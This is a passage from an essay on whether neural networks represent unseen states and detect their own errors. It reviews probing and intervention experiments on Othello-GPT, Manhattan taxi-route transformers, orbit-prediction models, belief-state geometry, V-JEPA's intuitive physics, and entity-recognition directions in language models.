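The researcher also needs an equivalent of the coffeepot, a case where the estimate should change for an ordinary reason, such as a photograph of the same woman 45 years later, with real wrinkles.

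The children in Keil's study saw the raccoon before the doctors changed it, whereas the network is given the disguise first. The order may matter. In another of Keil's experiments, children learned that an animal that looked like a horse had the insides and parents of a cow. They were slower to stop judging by appearance here than in the stories about surgery, so the wrinkle test is worth running in both orders.

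If the estimate and the predictions change together, the predictions may depend on the estimate, or the towel may have affected each of them separately. A modify intervention can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher goes back to the painted face and, without showing a second picture, changes the internal estimate from 70 to 25. If the network now predicts that the woman doesn't remember the moon landing, but still reports lines on her forehead and gives the same blood group, that prediction depends on a state separate from the network's reading of the lines.

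There are four possible results after the paint is revealed:

| Age estimate | Predictions about unseen traits | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70 | Stay the same | The network did not notice the paint or did not use what it noticed |
| Falls to 25 | Stay the same | The predictions do not depend on the state that the probe reads |
| Stays at 70 | Change | The state stands for how old she looks, and the network tracks her age elsewhere |
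| Falls to 25 | Change | The state stands for her age, if the intervention has the same effect |

If nothing changes, researchers could use a second probe to look for information about the paint. If they found it, the network would be like the vision-language models that have evidence of a dog's fifth leg and still answer "four". The network might still have assumed the woman was old, since people also keep assumptions despite good evidence against them.

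When only the estimate changes, the researcher has found a state that responds sensibly to make-up but not the one the network uses to answer questions, so the 70 may have been little more than a label. When only the predictions change, the network resembles the participants who told Asplin that the animal had become something else but would have babies like the original. The probe alone doesn't show that such a network tracks only appearances.

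If both change and the intervention confirms the connection, the network has gone beyond the visible lines and then withdrawn what it had inferred from them. Someone could still object that it has learned a longer list of patterns, in which a smeared towel goes with young people's traits. Asplin's unfamiliar animals suggest an answer. The researcher could use a disguise that was not in the training data, such as a latex mask, and teach the network a new fact, such as that everyone over 60 in a certain town carries a green card. The training would never pair green cards with disguises. If the network predicts that the woman has a green card and then drops the prediction when she takes off the mask, it can't be relying on a memorised link between disguises and cards.

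Even this result wouldn't show that the network had detected an error. To test that, the researcher would have to present the same smeared towel with a woman who had only painted on a few freckles, and whose age the network had already estimated at 25. The towel reveals paint in both cases, but it conflicts with the network's estimate only when the paint made the woman look old. An internal state that switched on for the painted wrinkles but not for the freckles would be a candidate for the error signal that Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya require. If activating that state directly also made the network revise an estimate it would otherwise have kept, the network would be using the state as an error signal.

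## What have experiments found inside trained networks?

To run the smeared-towel test, a researcher must know both what the network receives and what is true but missing from that input. Board games and street maps make this easy, because a simple program can work out the true position at every moment. Many of the best experiments therefore use transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, trained on lists of moves. A transformer receives a whole sequence at once, and at each place in the sequence its layers can use activity from earlier places. Within one pass, signals travel only from lower layers to higher ones.

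### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players place discs that are black on one side and white on the other on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. A record of the game lists only the squares in the order played, without the discs' colours.

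Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. In new games, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that open on the square C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on lists of Othello moves and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board as well as the game.

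Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that could only take weighted sums of the network's activity got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A more powerful probe, with its own hidden layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that probe may have computed the state of the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activity.

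Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this worry by using a probe to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a weighted sum classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. This makes sense because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so converting ownership to colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do.

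The 99.6% accuracy should be compared with what a probe could score without any information about flips, which Garg (2026) calculated in *How High Is 0.6?*. A predictor that used only who had placed each disc and how long ago, ignoring flips, got 81% of squares right in the "mine or yours" version. In Garg's own run of the experiment, the weighted-sum probe got about 99%, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. In the black-or-white version, the baseline was 80% and the weighted-sum probe got only 74%, so that probe showed nothing beyond who had placed the discs.

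### Turning over a disc inside the network

A probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether Othello-GPT used it, Li and colleagues changed the internal board:

1. They gave the network the first part of a game and read its board with the probe.
2. They altered the network's activity until the probe reported one disc, say the one on E6, as black instead of white.
3. They ran the rest of the network, repeating the alteration at each later layer.
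4. They compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal if E6 really were black.

Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed. The predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board. In another 1,000 trials, which used altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06. The training data contained no boards similar to these, so the network can't have been recalling them.

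Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with one line of arithmetic:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the activity at a layer, p is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α is the size of the push. Adding the push at every layer left an average of 0.10 errors for turning a disc over and 0.02 for erasing one.

The internal board therefore carries information that the network uses, but it can be wrong. After the change, the network's state for E6 corresponds to a black disc although the real game has a white one there, and the network then predicts moves that are illegal in the real game.

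Othello-GPT does all this in a single pass through its eight layers. A person would update the board after each move, but a game can have 60 moves, so the network can't make one update per layer. Nanda and colleagues found that it also encodes which discs each move turns over, although it has no loop for applying these changes one after another. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a weighted-sum probe could read the board even from a version with one layer.

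The network's move predictions don't depend only on its encoding of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found correct predictions in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network has shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the encoded board still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors.

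The list of moves fixes the colour of every disc, so someone who accepts the wrinkle argument can grant all of this and say that the network has found a very complicated pattern in its input. They would be right, so the Othello evidence can't refute premise 4 on its own. But "only responds to patterns" now has to cover a network that works out the state of a board it was never told about and uses that state to choose moves, which is very different from adding up the lines on a forehead.

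The researchers caused the errors on E6 themselves by changing the network's internal state. Someone can intervene partway through any causal chain, even a row of dominoes. Stronger evidence would come from finding a network that makes a mistake without intervention and tracing the mistake to an internal state that was wrong.

### Taxis that lose their way

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this with a network that had become a standard example of good prediction without a coherent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, had trained several transformers on routes through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks almost always chose a turn that the streets allowed.

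Vafa and colleagues argued that this is weak evidence of a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on this test. The one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. When they drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

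The shortest-route network also handled detours badly. Without them, 99% of its journeys were valid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, this fell to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. Yetman requires a representation to support behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and this network's navigation did not survive them. The random-walk network did much better, and still completed 51% of its journeys when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns.

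Beckmann and colleagues found a good map in the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity whether the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this map, they changed the taxi's location in the network's activity. For example, when the taxi was one block west of its destination, so that the right move was east, they subtracted the activity pattern for that corner and added the pattern for a corner one block north of the destination, where the right move was south. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the right move for the new corner. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when they used the pattern for a random intersection.

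The network also encoded how the streets connect. When the researchers switched on the pattern for one intersection and fed in a direction, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested.

The network got lost because the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of its activity and overlap. The test rides were also longer, usually starting about 32 moves from the destination, while a typical training ride started nine moves away. Late in a long ride, the signal for the taxi's true position can become weaker than the pattern for another intersection. The network then favours turns that are legal at that other intersection, but sometimes the taxi's real location has no such street. About 8.5% of the test rides included an illegal turn.

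This is what we would expect if the network had misrepresented where the taxi was. Beckmann and colleagues tested this with what Harding calls a correct intervention, which pushes a state towards the truth. In one group of these errors, a quarter of all the illegal turns, a wrong intersection had become the most active. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection removed 56% of the probability of an illegal turn. In other errors, the true intersection was sometimes still the most active, and several wrong ones together produced the illegal turn.

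The three kinds of training gave very different results:

| Routes used in training | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where moving the taxi usually worked | Test rides with no illegal turn | Score for equivalent routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.10 |
| Shortest, with some variation | 17.1% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 0.52 |

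Vafa and colleagues therefore seem to have been right about the first two networks and wrong about the third, which has an accurate map but sometimes tracks the current position incorrectly. These tracking errors do not fully explain the third network's failure. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the true position throughout every ride, the score for equivalent routes rose only to 0.69.

The choice of training games matters in Othello as well. Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello-GPT trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as if they led to different boards.

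The taxi network often recovers after the pattern for a wrong intersection replaces the right one. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so the next turn is usually still legal. The network also computes the taxi's position partly from where it placed the taxi a few moves earlier, which can bring it back to the right corner. This recovery can happen without any part of the network registering a mistake. Bickhard might like that the patterns group places by what a driver can do there, since he thinks the most basic representations indicate possible actions. But his frog also finds out when a flick of its tongue has failed, while the taxi network gets no signal after a move that the streets don't allow.

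The experiments that read and changed the taxi's position used single passes through the network. On the long rides, the network received its own earlier turns as input, so the only loop was outside the network.

### The right orbit and the wrong force

A network can also predict well using a different regularity from the one a researcher has in mind. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting their suns, and it learned to predict their positions accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it had already been using Newton's law of gravity, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong, and the law that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

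The same study gave Othello networks new tasks that depended on the board. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, even when the discs were in different places. This is some evidence against the idea that the board is all they had learned. It doesn't conflict with the experiments on E6, which showed only that the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the network's failure to find the law of gravity partly to how it received the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary starting code. These codes did not indicate that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, and the network learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds in its internal codes. Since gravity depends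 on distance, a network whose codes reflected distance so poorly had little chance of finding the law.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Networks given only the last few positions encoded the force, as in Newton's account. Both methods predict where the planet will go, so a researcher who saw only the predictions couldn't tell which one a network was using.

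This limits what the failed force test can show. A network that fits ellipses does not represent gravity, but it may well represent the shape of an orbit. In that case, it would be wrong about the shape if a passing star disturbed the planet. The test also measures what a network learns next, because the extra training changes its weights. That would matter most to someone like Buckner, who thinks a state's content depends on how further learning would revise it.

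### Guessing at a state that the data leave open

The moves in an Othello game determine the board position, but in the machine-in-a-box example the printed digits were never enough to tell which state the machine was in, so a good predictor had to work with probabilities. Experiments with networks trained on problems like the machine's bear more directly on premise 4, because the input doesn't fully reveal what has to be inferred.

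The best-known experiment is from Shai and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol from simple random processes with hidden states. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, and any state can produce any symbol. An ideal observer who knew how the process worked would assign a probability to each state, say 70%, 20% and 10%. We can plot these probabilities as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

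Although nobody showed the network the hidden states or the triangle, Shai and colleagues found that a weighted sum of its activity gave the ideal observer's probabilities, and plotting the results reproduced the fractal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe later work on how the network does this without a loop. The network adds up small corrections, one from each earlier symbol.

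A classifier that sorts photographs into "old" and "young" is trained on labels for the same property that the researcher then looks for inside it, so finding it there is unsurprising. The transformer, by contrast, was trained only on symbols. Information about the hidden state was useful in that training only because the hidden state affects which symbols come later.

The evidence is mainly of the first kind, information. To show that the network uses this information, a researcher would have to move the internal point from one part of the triangle to another and check that the predicted symbols changed to match. And if the network always has the correct probabilities, there is still the question of what, if anything, it has got wrong, as with the network that watched the box.

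The possibility of error is easier to see in Garg's main experiment, because the hidden thing is a quantity. The experiment used a transformer that combines the results of several studies of the same question, such as ten trials of one drug. The results differ partly because each trial has a limited number of patients, and partly because the drug may really work better in some places than in others. The network receives each trial's result and its sampling variance, σ², which measures the first kind of variation. It has to predict the drug's average effect without receiving τ², which measures the second kind.

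To do this well, it needs an estimate of τ², because the best weight for a trial is

w = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose a large trial has a sampling variance of 0.1 and a small one 0.4. If the drug works equally well everywhere, τ² is 0, the weights are 10 and 2.5, and the large trial should count four times as much as the small one. If τ² is 0.5, the weights are about 1.67 and 1.11, and the large trial should count only 1.5 times as much.

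The same spread of results can arise because the trials are noisy or because the drug's effect is inconsistent. To tell these apart, the network has to discount the variation that σ² explains, much as we discount the sunlight when we see a lump of coal as black.

Garg's probe accounted for 64% of the variation in τ². The best possible score, given all the trial results and unlimited computation, was 76%, so the network had captured 84% of what the data could reveal. When Garg switched to noisier trials, the probe's score fell to 34%, but the best possible score also fell, to 40%. The network was therefore still capturing 85% of what the data could reveal.

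An estimate of τ² can be too high or too low, and here it often must be, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't determine τ² from a few trials. On data like its training data, the network's prediction error was within 3% of that of an ideal method that knew τ² exactly, which suggests that the network used its estimate. This is likely but untested, because Garg did not change the estimate to see whether the predictions changed. The experiment also provides no evidence about whether the network could detect a bad estimate. The networks were small but strictly feedforward, with one pass for each set of trials.

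Defenders of premise 4 could still describe the network's state as a response to a pattern, the spread left over after allowing for σ². But the only reason to calculate that spread is that it is evidence about how much the drug's effect varies, and the drug's effect isn't in the input.

### A ball that disappears behind a screen

Psychologists test what babies expect by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. Babies tend to look longer at this than at the ordinary outcome. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues adapted the method for networks in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

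Their main network, V-JEPA, came from the technology company Meta. It learned from ordinary videos with parts covered up. It did not have to fill in the missing pixels. One part of the system, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers, and another part, the predictor, estimates the numbers for the part that is covered. In the test, the predictor received the beginning of a clip and estimated the numbers for the next few frames. The measure of surprise was the average difference between these and the encoder's numbers for the frames that actually came:

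surprise = average of |predicted − observed|

Suppose one of the numbers is high when there is a ball in view. The predictor gives 0.9 for the moment when the screen drops. If the ball is there, the encoder gives 0.8, and the difference is 0.1. If the ball has vanished, the encoder gives 0.1, and the difference is 0.8. (Real systems use many numbers, and single ones rarely have such a clear meaning.)

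Garrido and colleagues compared the surprise for possible and impossible versions of the same scene. On the IntPhys test set, the impossible version produced more surprise 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On two other sets, the figures were 66% and 62%.

The two versions of a scene are so similar that it is hard to explain the result by the impossible clip looking strange. An empty floor is normal, and it is surprising only after a ball has rolled behind the screen. At that point the predictor's output goes beyond the visible frames, and it is wrong when the ball is missing.

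The ability was fragile. Later in 2025, Bordes and colleagues published *IntPhys 2*, which used more complicated scenes. Most of the networks they tested scored close to chance, while people were nearly perfect. A high score on simple scenes may therefore reflect knowledge of how a few kinds of object usually move, rather than a general expectation that things continue to exist.

Whether V-JEPA detected its own errors depends on what calculated the difference between its expectation and its observation. During training, the training program calculated it and used it to adjust the weights. In the test, the researchers calculated it. V-JEPA supplied both the expectation and the observation, but no later part of the network compared them or used the result. The same was true of the autoencoder for faces.

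As with the autoencoder, an engineer could add a layer for the subtraction without adding any feedback. V-JEPA has no loops, and it processes all the frames of a clip together, so it doesn't need a memory to connect the empty floor with the ball. The extra layer would give it an error signal, but the signal would have no effect unless something used it to change the next prediction. The experiment shows that V-JEPA has information about things out of sight and makes predictions that can be false, but not that it detects when they are false.

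### Signals of being wrong

Cao and colleagues looked for something like an error signal in Othello-GPT. They gave it games containing an illegal move and found that probes could separate illegal moves from legal ones. They also tried a measure that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. For a randomly chosen pair of one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, and a more refined version does so up to 75% of the time.

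The researchers calculated the measure themselves, and they leave open whether the activity behind it affects the network. Also, an illegal move in the record is someone else's mistake, not the network's. A signal that responds to odd input is like a unit that responds to any smeared towel, whether or not the paint caused the network to make a mistake.

Li and colleagues found something that looks more like self-correction. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 in the network's internal activity, and the next layer flipped it back. The change lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. The next layer may simply have worked out C4 again, since attention gives each layer access to activity from earlier in the game, which the researchers had left unchanged. That would remove the error without the network having detected it.

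Large language models provide better evidence of a signal that a network uses. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) reports directions in the activity of Google's Gemma models that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. Pushing the activity one way made a model refuse questions about familiar names, while pushing it the other way made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

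In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in an older Claude model. By default, the model tended to decline to answer. When a question mentioned someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a state for known names suppressed this default and the model answered. When asked which sport Michael Batkin (a made-up name) played, it replied that it didn't know. When the researchers switched on the state for known answers, it replied that he played chess.

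These states carry information about the model's own knowledge, and changing them changes its answers. They can also be wrong, as when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues think this is one way false answers arise. The signal appears within a single pass, before the model has produced any of its answer.

For the same reason, it is not quite the signal that premise 3 requires. It indicates that a mistake is likely, not that a particular judgement was false. Kumaran and colleagues' work on language models that detect and sometimes correct their own errors comes closer, because there the model has already given an answer that can be wrong. A model that revises a written answer uses the loop through the text, which the face classifier lacks.
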